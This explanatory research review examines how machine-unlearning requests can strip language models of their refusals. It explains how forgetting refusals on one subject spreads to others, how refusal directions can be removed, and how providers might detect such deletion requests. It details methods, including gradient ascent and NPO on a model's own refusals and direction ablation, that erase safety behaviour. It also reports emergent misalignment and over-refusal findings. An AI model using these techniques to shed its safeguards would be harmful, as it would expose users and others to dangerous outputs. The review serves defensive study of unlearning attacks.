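The figure is correct, but it reflects the low starting rate more than the damage. If Phi's rate had been zero before unlearning, the multiple would have been infinite. Its original rate of 0.4% is about 20 responses. Because that rate is rounded, the true count could be anywhere from 18 to 22, and the multiple anywhere from 174 to 213. On HEx-PHI, the same unlearned model reached almost the same score, 77.3, but the original model had started at 5.0, so the increase was only 15.5-fold.

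The averages in Song and colleagues' abstract have the same weakness. They show an 11-fold increase for LLaMA and a 61.8-fold increase for Phi, which makes Phi look almost six times as badly affected. Each average is the mean of eight ratios, one for each algorithm on each test set. For Phi, the four ratios on HEx-PHI average 10.7 and the four on LLM-LAT average 113.

Averaging the scores themselves gives a very different result, with the two models losing about the same amount of safety. Across the four algorithms, LLaMA's mean HEx-PHI score rose from 7.3 to 50.8 and Phi's from 5.0 to 53.3. On LLM-LAT, LLaMA's mean rose from 2.8 to 42.3 and Phi's from 0.4 to 45.2.

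The paper's 61.8 average is also slightly inconsistent with a note that excludes Phi's ascent scores from comparisons because its output there is prone to gibberish. The average works out only with those scores included. Dropping them would raise it to 70.9, so the inconsistency doesn't exaggerate the result. In an appendix on their code and data, Song and colleagues restate the main finding as a more than tenfold increase. That is true of 9 of the 16 combinations in the table, but of none of LLaMA's four on HEx-PHI.

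### How much depends on the classifier?

LLaMA-Guard is also a language model, and it makes mistakes. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) compared the version that Song and colleagues used with five human raters. Excluding cases where the raters were unsure, it agreed with them 77.67% of the time. The raters agreed with one another 75.48% of the time. LLaMA-Guard therefore agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, but the raters' disagreement casts doubt on the idea of a single correct harmfulness score.

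Those figures don't show whether the classifier flags too much or too little. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) provides some evidence. In that paper, a DeepSeek-based judge relabelled 400 responses from a safety-trained model. Of the 62 responses that Llama Guard had marked unsafe, the second judge marked 26 safe. Of the 338 marked safe, it marked 13 unsafe. In a comparison involving 252 flagged responses from the base model, the second judge was also stricter about what counts as unsafe and disagreed with about 40% of the labels.

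If the second judge had disagreed at the same rates about LLaMA's responses on HEx-PHI, the original score of 7.3 would become about 8 and the score of 67.0 after NPO would become about 40, a fivefold rise instead of a ninefold one. These error rates come from another model and other requests, so the adjusted scores are only rough estimates. But to account for the whole rise, classifier error would have to be far larger than this and appear only after unlearning.

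Other judging methods can differ much more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate harmful requests into languages with little training data. Keyword matching gave a mean success rate of 96.0%, while a language model following detailed scoring rules gave 2.7%. Song and colleagues didn't use keyword matching, so a gap that size is unlikely here, but comparing their percentages with another paper's is still risky unless both used the same judge.

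Nguyen and colleagues also found that repeating a request can produce an unsafe answer after an initial refusal. Phi's starting rate of 0.4% counts only one response per request. If each try had an independent 0.4% chance of an unsafe answer, ten tries would produce at least one for about 4% of requests. The unlearned model's rate can't exceed 100%, so it could then be at most about 25 times the original's. Real attempts aren't independent, and some requests would never produce an unsafe answer, but testing each request once makes the original model look safer than it would be against a persistent user.

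### Tuned settings and a missing control

Song and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each algorithm and model, aiming to unlearn effectively without much harm to general ability. The stable benchmark scores partly reflect that choice. A real attacker couldn't choose the learning rate, because the provider picks the settings.

The settings can still be realistic, since a competent provider also wants a model that forgets what it should and otherwise still works. But that provider would tune its algorithm on addresses or song lyrics, and the best values for those may be too weak or too strong for refusals. Song and colleagues don't show how harmfulness changes across learning rates, so we can't easily tell whether the damage appears under most sensible settings or only a few. They also didn't include a retain set of refusals to preserve the behavior.

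Song and colleagues also don't report a run that forgets only ordinary text, which would show how much safety a model loses from unlearning regardless of what it forgets. Their closest comparison, with public safety data, suggests that the content of the forget set matters a great deal. Li and colleagues, who studied hostile requests to forget knowledge, used a stricter control, comparing each chosen request with a random one of the same size from the same pool of removable material. A similar control, with ordinary text in place of refusals, would isolate the effect that Song and colleagues want to measure.

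### Larger and newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments, or a test of forget requests that cover the whole set of refusals on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Both open models date from 2024 and are small even by that year's standards. The closest independent evidence, Mushtaq and colleagues' work on single topics, also used fairly small models. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and saw a smaller increase, but GPT-4o is also from 2024.

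Song and colleagues published their code and data, and they report in their appendix that the unlearning experiments took less than one hour of GPU time per model. Someone with access to two high-end graphics cards could repeat them on another small model in an afternoon, so the computing required doesn't explain the gap.

Two related studies give some idea of what a replication might find. In the first, *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had models unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity texts with an algorithm that changes the model's internal representation of those texts. When they set it to remove the part of the representation associated with refusal, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on a set of AdvBench requests fell from 98.1% to 1.9%. When they used a random direction instead, the rate stayed at 98.1%.

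This 8-billion-parameter model, more than twice the size of the ones above, lost nearly all of its refusals. Its MMLU score also dropped from 63.8 to 55.1, more than twice the largest drop in Song and colleagues' runs, and a provider would probably notice. Some of that drop may come from forgetting the hazardous texts, which was the purpose of the unlearning. The refusal figures come from matching stock phrases, so they don't show how many of the new answers were harmful. Whoever runs this algorithm also has to select the refusal direction, which a user who can only submit texts cannot do.

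The second study covers newer models but uses fine-tuning rather than a forget request. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) weakened refusals in 16 models by training them on data that contained nothing harmful. They report the percentage of safe responses on HEx-PHI, and subtracting it from 100 gives a harmfulness score. That score rose from 0.9 to 54.2 for GPT-oss-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, and from 3.0 to 47.9 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

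Unlike Song and colleagues, Guo and colleagues included ordinary fine-tuning as a control. Fine-tuning on the same harmless material raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.9 to 20.6, while their method raised it to 60.6. Further training of almost any kind can therefore cause a sizeable loss of safety, and training that specifically interferes with refusals can cause a much larger one.

Their method shows that the refusals of some 2025 models are still easy to weaken by changing the weights, and that size alone offers little protection. Llama-3.3-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B and started from the same score, ended at 58.5. The method is not a substitute for testing a forget request, however, because it makes chosen text more likely, whereas unlearning makes refusals less likely.

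## Why does forgetting refusals on one subject weaken refusals on others?

In experiments that Mushtaq and colleagues presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in July 2026, making a model forget its refusals on one subject often weakened its refusals on others. After a Qwen model forgot its refusals about physical safety, its refusal rate on cybersecurity prompts fell from 93% to 13%, although the forget set was meant to contain nothing about cybersecurity.

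### Seven subjects, two requests

The experiments applied NPO to two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, one subject at a time. The cybersecurity forget set held 620 of Mistral's refusals or 700 of Qwen's. For "safety", GPT-3.5 sorted prompts from public benchmarks by subject, and Mushtaq and colleagues kept the 637 it classed as physical safety. "Safety" therefore has a much narrower meaning here than in "safety training".

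As a baseline, they fine-tuned each model on the same prompts, paired with answers from an unaligned model. The tables give refusal rates in percent, plus MMLU scores. For bias and toxicity, the figure is the percentage of responses the judge did not find biased or toxic. The "risky-sounding" row covers harmless prompts that a model may mistake for harmful ones, so a lower refusal rate is better.

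**Mistral-7B**

| Test | Original | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, fine-tuned | Safety, unlearned | Safety, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 75.0 | 36.6 | 25.8 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 39.5 | 45.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99.0 | 100 | 96.5 | 93.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 38.5 | 16.7 | 30.2 |
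| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 17.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 16.7 | 8.7 |
| Risky-sounding | 42.0 | 44.5 | 37.5 | 34.5 | 17.0 |
| MMLU | 59.1 | 59.4 | 59.7 | 58.0 | 56.9 |

**Qwen-2.5-7B**

| Test | Original | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, fine-tuned | Safety, unlearned | Safety, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 5.0 |
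| Safety | 98.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 | 18.3 | 13.2 |
| Bias | 100 | 94.5 | 94.0 | 62.0 | 34.5 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.0 | 62.0 |
| Medical and legal | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 21.9 |
| Privacy | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.5 | 25.0 | 12.0 |
| Sensitive content | 35.0 | 24.6 | 33.3 | 7.0 | 17.5 |
| Risky-sounding | 51.5 | 47.0 | 49.0 | 10.5 | 17.0 |
| MMLU | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 65.5 |

The subject mattered much more than the method. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals lowered scores on the six other subjects by an average of 6.4 points in Mistral and 3.8 in Qwen, and fine-tuning lowered them by 5.8 and 3.9. Unlearning safety refusals lowered scores on the other subjects by 28.5 points in Mistral and 31.7 in Qwen, and fine-tuning lowered them by 24.9 and 41.5. Both methods therefore weaken refusals on other subjects. Unlearning barely changed Qwen's MMLU score, whereas fine-tuning on safety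 lowered it by 6 points.

Forgetting safety refusals left both models with a lower refusal rate on cybersecurity than on safety, partly because the cybersecurity rate started lower. Odds, the number of refusals per non-refusal, give a fairer comparison. The odds of refusing fell more on safety than on cybersecurity, by about 27-fold versus 18-fold in Mistral and about 220-fold versus 90-fold in Qwen. The difference between subjects was larger after forgetting cybersecurity refusals. The odds then fell 32-fold on cybersecurity and 9-fold on safety in Mistral, and 120-fold and 5-fold in Qwen.

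The training method may explain some of Qwen's contrast. Mushtaq and colleagues used LoRA for the cybersecurity request, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, but they trained all of Qwen's weights for the safety request. They used LoRA for both requests on Mistral, which shows a similar contrast, so the method can't be the whole explanation. They report one figure per condition, with only 100 test prompts for cybersecurity and 200 each for bias and toxicity. A drop from 93 to 13 is far outside sampling error, but Qwen's drop from 98 to 91 on safety is only weak evidence that forgetting cybersecurity refusals weakens other refusals in that model.

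### Do overlapping concepts explain the spread?

Mushtaq and colleagues propose that damage spreads between subjects that overlap inside the model. They ran 200 prompts per subject through the original model and recorded its activations (the numbers that represent a token at each layer) at each prompt's last token. After subtracting the average, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the activations varied most, and called it the subject's concept vector. They then compared this vector c with the activations h from prompts on other subjects, using cosine similarity:

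cos(c, h) = (c · h) / (|c| |h|)

The result is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

They made the comparison at layer 5, an early layer, because *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) had traced refusals back to early features tied to a prompt's subject. In a prompt about hugging, for instance, the most influential feature was one for sexual content.

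In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to the safety prompts, while the safety vector overlapped with every other subject. The damage followed the same pattern, as forgetting cybersecurity refusals mainly weakened refusals on safety, and forgetting safety refusals weakened them on nearly every subject.

The correlation is based on two concept vectors, so it can't establish a cause. The vectors are also hard to interpret. PCA finds how the prompts within a subject differ from one another, and the largest difference could be their length or format rather than anything about cybersecurity. A better test would measure the overlap among a dozen subjects, use it to predict the damage from each request, and only then run the unlearning. Reducing the overlap between two subjects and checking whether the damage spreads less would test the cause directly.

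Research on forgetting facts gives the idea some independent support. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) and *GONE* (2026) report that unlearning does more damage to retained items whose internal representations are closer to the forget set. *RippleBench* (2025) found a similar pattern for biology questions, with accuracy lowest near the forgotten topic and recovering with distance. But the damage to facts was quite local, with accuracy falling much less on other questions about the same topic than on the exact questions the model was supposed to forget. Damage to refusals seems to spread further, which suggests that refusals have more in common with each other than facts do.

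### A shared refusal signal

The update rule shows what refusals would need to have in common. Let g_A be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal on subject A, and g_B the same for subject B. One small ascent step on A changes the weights by −η g_A. To a first approximation, the log-probability of the refusal on B then changes by

−η (g_A · g_B)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the refusal on B becomes less likely too. If they are perpendicular, the refusal on B is unaffected. NPO multiplies the step by its weight W, which changes the size of the effect but not its sign.

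Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat during safety training. The gradients from harmful requests were similar and lay mostly in a few shared directions, while those from ordinary requests were more scattered. They were trying to explain why models refuse harmless questions and didn't study unlearning. But since gradient ascent reverses the sign of the safety-training updates, the similarity that helps a model learn refusals on many subjects at once should also help it forget them together.

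There is evidence of a shared signal in the activations as well. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Researchers looked for a direction, r, that controlled refusal in the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found one that worked in each. When they removed the part of the activations that lay along r, the models answered many harmful requests that they had previously refused. When they added r, the models refused harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might cause strain.

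If all refusals depend on one such signal, weakening it to suppress refusals on a single subject would weaken refusals on every subject. Qwen's results fit this account. After the model forgot its safety refusals, it also refused only 10.5% of harmless but risky-sounding prompts, down from 51.5%, as if its general tendency to refuse had weakened.

A single signal shared equally by all subjects can't explain how uneven the damage was, though. If the log-odds of refusing on each subject were the sum of a shared score and a score for that subject alone, and a forget set on one subject lowered both scores equally, the log-odds on every other subject would fall by half as much. When the odds of refusing on cybersecurity fall 32-fold, the odds on all other subjects should then fall by the square root of 32, or a little under 6-fold. In Mistral they fell 9-fold on safety, but only 1.6-fold on bias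 and not at all on privacy.

### More than one direction

Later work has found that more than one direction can control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several that worked independently of one another. They also found cones of directions, in which any mixture of a few basic directions controlled refusal too.

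Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals about hate speech and crime and replies to incomplete or impossible requests. In a Gemma model, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Adding almost any of these directions still made the three tested models refuse more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

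By contrast, removing the hate-speech direction reversed only 6.5% of refusals in Qwen, 19.1% in Llama and 0.4% in Gemma, on prompts covering all 11 kinds of refusal. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 reversed 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core but also have features specific to a subject or style. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) supports the claim that some features are specific. In a Gemma model, removing features tied either to harmful content or to requests for the model's hidden instructions selectively reduced refusals of that kind.

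The unlearning results fit the idea that refusal has a common core with subject-specific parts better than the idea that it is a single direction. The cybersecurity forget set may have mostly changed the parts specific to cybersecurity and related subjects, while the physical-safety set may have changed more of the core. Nobody seems to have checked this by comparing the core before and after a forget request. Unlearning also differs from removing a direction because it can change many weights at once and continues until training stops.

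*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals that a model gives because it lacks the knowledge to answer. The two shared a direction, but a classifier trained on safety refusals worked better on knowledge refusals than one trained on knowledge refusals did on safety refusals. The paper attributes this to the safety direction capturing more of the common signal. A similar asymmetry could explain why forgetting refusals about physical harm weakens other refusals more than forgetting refusals about hacking does.

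Different types of harmful answers also seem to rely on a shared mechanism. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified weights that helped models produce one type of harmful text, such as malware, and set them to zero. The models then produced far less of other types of harmful text, such as hate speech. In *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026), rewarding models for harmful answers in one category led to harmful answers in nearly all others, with privacy the main exception. Forgetting refusals on one subject may therefore affect other subjects in two ways, by weakening the refusal signal and by strengthening this shared mechanism, but the unlearning experiments can't separate the two effects.

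### The first few words

Refusals on different subjects also begin in much the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

Refusals depend heavily on those openings. Qi and colleagues took base models, which had no safety training, and started their responses with the first few words of a refusal. With "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a sentence with that opening usually continues. Safety training can therefore prevent many harmful responses by making the opening more likely, without changing much of what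 comes after it.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on the same harmful answers. It measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as those probabilities differ more. The divergence was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Harmful fine-tuning also changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most, and six gradient steps raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%.

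Refusals about hacking and refusals about poison contain different explanations but start with nearly the same few words. An update that makes "I cannot" less likely after hacking prompts changes weights that also produce "I cannot" after other prompts. Mushtaq and colleagues have some direct evidence of this. As Qwen forgot its safety refusals, the KL divergence between the original and changed models at the first token also rose on subjects outside the forget set. The measure doesn't show which words gained or lost probability, but together with the falling refusal rates it suggests that the model was becoming less likely to start with the usual opening words of a refusal.

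How much a refusal depends on its opening words may vary with training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order in which models saw their preference pairs and compared the result with ordinary DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response, the average suppression of unsafe text was 9.0 on the paper's scale, up from 3.3 with ordinary DPO. A model trained this way might resist giving a harmful answer even after losing the usual opening words of a refusal. Whether it would also lose fewer refusals on other subjects remains untested.

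### Is this emergent misalignment?

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread "emergent misalignment". The term comes from Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including calls to eradicate humanity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a rise in misaligned behavior that fine-tuning causes on prompts and content outside the training subject, and that a loss of ability does not explain. The paper treats weakened refusals as a related but distinct problem.

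A model can lack refusals without being malicious. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. It scored 7% for misalignment on 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The misaligned responses came from a few narrow areas, and the model showed no general malice. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made it broadly misaligned, about as much as it did the ordinary version.

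Misalignment can also rise while refusals hardly change. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured the increase in eight kinds of bad behavior on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.31 on average, but its refusal rate fell by only 4 percentage points. Gemma-3-12B scored 0.22, and its refusal rate rose slightly.

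For five of their seven subjects, Mushtaq and colleagues measured only whether the model refused. A model that answers a hacking question after forgetting refusals about physical harm has become more compliant, which is dangerous, but it is still doing what the user asked. They didn't report answers to open-ended questions, which would show whether the model had also become hostile unprompted.

Their bias results come closer to emergent misalignment. Each prompt describes an ambiguous situation, for example two people of different religions seen fleeing before a bomb goes off, and asks who probably planted it. A fair response is that it is unclear. After forgetting its safety refusals, Qwen gave biased or toxic responses to 38% of these prompts, up from none. This could count as emergent misalignment because it is bad behavior on an unrelated subject. But "it is unclear" is also a way of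 declining to answer. A model that has become less likely to decline may simply pick one of the two people, so the results don't show whether its attitude toward any group has changed. "Spread of refusal loss" would describe most of the evidence more accurately than "emergent misalignment".

### What a request to forget harmlessness would do

If a provider agreed to make its model forget "harmlessness", the obvious forget set would be a broad mixture of refusals. The findings above suggest that this mixture would do more damage than refusals on one subject, because the subject-specific parts of the updates would partly cancel out while the shared part added up. In the closest comparison, Joad and colleagues found that removing their mixed direction reversed most refusals, while removing a single-subject direction usually did not. Song and colleagues' full forget set was also a mixture, and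 harmful responses rose in all ten categories they tested.

The provider might instead represent the concept as a direction in the model's activations. Dang and colleagues defined the refusal direction as the difference between activations on harmless and harmful prompts, so trying to remove "harmlessness" could easily target the same direction. Removing it eliminated almost all of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusals.

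In either case, the model could probably still recognise harm. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and can still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found the two in different layers of a multilingual model. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to the direction that marked harm, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at any layer. Similarly, the models that Orgad and colleagues altered produced less harmful text but could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. A model might therefore correctly label requests as harmful or harmless in a test, and then answer the harmful ones.

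The cybersecurity request left most of Mistral's other scores nearly unchanged, so a provider that tested only bias and privacy afterward would have missed the 30-point drop in safety. Mushtaq and colleagues therefore recommend testing a broad range of subjects even when a request is limited to one. They also recovered some of the lost refusals by adding examples from the affected subjects to the retain set, but a provider can only choose those examples well if it knows which subjects were affected.

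## Does the request have to name real training data, and who may ask for it?

The models themselves generated the refusals in Song and colleagues' main forget sets. These refusals may never have been in any training file, so it is odd to ask a provider to delete them.

With D for the training data and F for the forget set, as before, suppose that F and D have nothing in common. Then D − F is just D, and

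Train(D − F) = Train(D)

If the request names replies that were never in the training set D, exact unlearning would return a model that refuses as often as the old one, so the correct response would be to leave the model alone. Approximate unlearning lacks this safeguard. D doesn't appear in the forgetting terms of gradient ascent, NPO, DPO or task-vector subtraction, so all four make a reply less likely whether or not it was ever training data.

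### Untraining an example, unlearning a behavior

This is the gap between untraining, whose target is Train(D − F), and unlearning a whole behavior, which Triantafillou and colleagues treat as separate goals. How much untraining has to undo depends on how far the model relies on the examples. They measure this with a memorization score, which compares models trained with example i and without it:

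score(i) = Pr[right answer to i, trained with i] − Pr[right answer to i, trained without i]

Suppose a model recites somebody's phone number 90% of the time if the number was in its training data, and never otherwise. The phone number scores 0.9, the difference between those two rates, so deleting it should change the model's answer. One refusal demonstration among thousands might score zero, because the model would refuse that request just as often without it. Correctly untraining such examples leaves the model unchanged.

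The score covers one example at a time, however. Each of 10,000 refusal demonstrations could score zero even if deleting all 10,000 would leave a model that rarely refuses. The effect of deleting an example depends on how many similar ones remain. In Triantafillou and colleagues' illustration, a shape classifier unlearns two circles and a star. It still recognises the circles because the remaining data has plenty of others, but it gets the star wrong. Similarly, a language model would probably still refuse to explain bomb-making after unlearning one example of that refusal, but it could stop refusing on a subject that safety training barely covers if it unlearned an example there.

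Unlearning, in their narrower sense, aims instead for Train(D − F_all), where F_all is every training example that shows a behavior. The forget set is only a sample of F_all, so the algorithm has to generalize from it. For refusals, F_all would include every refusal demonstration, every preference pair that favors a refusal, and any refusals in ordinary chat data. A user who submits 500 refusals as a deletion request is asking for untraining at most, but gets something much closer to unlearning.

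A provider can't simply ban forget sets that come from outside the training data D. Triantafillou and colleagues note that people who remove dangerous knowledge often work on models whose training data they don't control, so their forget sets may not come from that data. Using outside texts makes sense when the provider itself has decided to remove a behavior, but much less sense when a user supplies them and invokes a right to delete data.

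Asking a model to forget facts it never learned can do a different kind of damage, to its other knowledge. In an experiment in *Confess What You Know*, a model memorised facts about invented authors and was then trained with gradient ascent to forget 100 of those facts. Adding 100 facts the model had never seen to the request barely improved the forgetting. But because the update had nothing specific to erase for the extra facts, it disturbed what the model knew about other authors. The average probability it gave to correct answers about them fell to 0.41, compared with 0.66 without the extra facts.

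A model's own refusals are an intermediate case. The exact text may be missing from the training data, but the model already gives it a high probability, so the update has a target. That may be why Song and colleagues' models lost their refusals while keeping most of their general ability.

### Own refusals, another model's refusals and public data

Song and colleagues also tried three other forget sets. One contained harmful questions from HH-RLHF with their safe answers, and another contained only the safe answers. With the third, LLaMA had to forget Phi's refusals and Phi had to forget LLaMA's. All three raised harmfulness scores to some extent, but forgetting the model's own refusals raised them most, whether the algorithm was DPO, NPO or task-vector subtraction.

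These are the HEx-PHI scores for DPO:

| Forget set | LLaMA | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| HH-RLHF questions and safe answers | 28.0 | 7.0 |
| The model's own refusals | 61.3 | 77.3 |

LLaMA's unsafe responses rose substantially, from 22 to about 84 out of 300 (28.0%). Phi's rose from 15 to 21, which could easily be chance.

Part of the reason may be the content of HH-RLHF. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, decided against using it to teach refusals because its answers to malicious questions are often generic and don't reasonably refuse. Forgetting such answers needn't weaken refusal. Suppose the toy model had a fourth output, a polite but evasive answer with a probability of 0.01, and the probability of refusal were lowered to 0.94 to make room. One ascent step against the evasive answer would raise the refusal logit by 0.94η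 and the comply logit by only 0.04η, widening the gap between them. In a real network, safe answers share words and weights with refusals, so forgetting those answers can still damage refusal, as it seems to have done in LLaMA.

Suppressing another model's refusals should have an intermediate effect, since models open their refusals in similar ways but don't finish them identically. The target model's own refusals are the replies it was most likely to give, so suppressing them has the most direct effect.

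A forget set doesn't seem to do more harm when it contains real training data. Microsoft's technical report on Phi-3 lists a modified form of HH-RLHF among its safety training data, yet Phi was the model that hardly changed. This is a single comparison, and the modifications may have replaced the answers that Song and colleagues used. Still, a requester who has never seen the training data appears to be at no disadvantage, because they can get the most damaging texts from the model itself.

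### What would deleting real safety data do?

Exactly unlearning a set of safety examples is equivalent to training the model without them. Studies that vary the amount of safety data can therefore show roughly what exact unlearning would do.

Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus up to 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals. Without any safety examples, LLaMA-7B responded unsafely to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. With 2,000, the model became overcautious on more than half of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, so a provider with that many might get fewer needless refusals by deleting half. The model would probably not become much less safe, because most of the damage would come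 from deleting the last few hundred.

Later work gives similar numbers. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that about 1,000 examples were enough for strong safety in models that write out their reasoning. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) applied Bianchi and colleagues' approach to newer Mistral and Llama models, and harmful responses rose noticeably as the number of safe examples fell. With a different loss function, 100 harmful prompts were enough to keep harmful responses low. How much data can be deleted before the model becomes less safe therefore depends on the training method.

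Two studies removed the safety data altogether, with different results. In *Tulu 3* (2024), an account of how one group trained an open model, leaving the safety datasets out of fine-tuning cut an 8-billion-parameter model's safety score from 93.1 to 74.7, while its MMLU score barely changed (62.1 to 62.0). Some of the remaining safety may have come from ordinary chat data, since Bianchi and colleagues point out that models trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT pick up some of its caution. In *AgentAlign* (2025), which concerns models that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions, removing the harmful-request examples returned harm scores almost to where they had been before the training, so the rest of the data evidently contributed little to refusal.

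Resisting attack prompts may require more training data than ordinary refusals do. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained a small Qwen model with DPO and found that it resisted one such attack better when trained on more preference pairs. They ran the larger settings only once each, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But a deletion that leaves ordinary refusals intact could still make a model easier to trick.

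These studies mostly removed examples across all subjects at once. A real deletion might be concentrated in one subject, for instance if one contractor wrote nearly all the examples about self-harm. The total would then fall only slightly, but the model could become much worse at refusing requests on that subject.

### Can a provider check that the data is real?

A provider that has kept its training data can search it for the submitted text. An exact search takes little compute but misses reworded copies. A near-duplicate search finds more of them, but someone has to decide how similar a text must be to count as a match.

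Stock refusals make even an exact match hard to interpret. The training data in *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in multi-turn conversations, has 400 preferred answers to harmful requests but only 222 distinct refusals, with a median length of 14 words. A refusal that somebody copies from a chat window could match several training examples by coincidence, so a match wouldn't show that the requester wrote any of them. Searching for the harmful request and the refusal as a pair would reduce accidental matches but not eliminate them, because collections of harmful requests such as AdvBench are public and providers may train on them.

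Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested what can happen if a provider assumes that every submitted example was in the training set, in *Unlearn and Burn*, published at ICLR 2025. They studied image classifiers that unlearn by gradient ascent. The attacker asks a classifier to forget 10 to 100 altered copies of training images. An attacker with full access to the model reduced test accuracy to as low as 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%, and 0.4% on the larger ImageNet. An attacker who could only query the model's loss reduced it to 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on ImageNet.

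Huang and colleagues then tried six checks that compare a submitted image, or a compact fingerprint of it, with stored training images. A useful check must also accept honest copies, including ones that lost detail through JPEG compression. They scored the checks by AUROC, the probability that a check rates a random bad request as more suspicious than a random honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Most checks scored above 0.7 when the attacker altered the images freely. When the alterations were small, scores often fell well below 0.5, because the altered images were closer to the originals than the honest copies were.

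They also suggest that a provider find the stored training example closest to the submitted one and forget that instead. This keeps outside data away from the algorithm, but carefully chosen real data can also do harm. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten real images and had the classifier forget each set. The worst set raised the error on the remaining training data to 30.9%, against 3.8% for an ordinary one. In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that carefully chosen training examples also did more damage than random ones in language models.

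Replacing the submitted text with its closest match in the training data would do little to protect refusals. If the submitted text is one of the model's own refusals, the closest match is probably a real refusal demonstration, and gradient ascent on that would suppress refusals too. Searching the training data is more useful for identifying where a match comes from. If it comes from the safety data, the provider has good reason to stop before changing any weights.

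A provider without its training data might try a statistical membership test, which infers from a model's behavior whether the model trained on a given text. Simple versions treat an unusually high probability as a sign of training, and they can fail on refusals in both directions. They may mistake a refusal the model wrote for training data, because the model assigns its own output a high probability. They may also miss a real refusal demonstration with a memorization score near zero, because it leaves almost no trace of its own.

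### Who has the right to ask?

The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR covers only the requester's own personal data, which Article 4 defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request" doesn't relate to any such person, so nobody can use Article 17 to have a model unlearn it.

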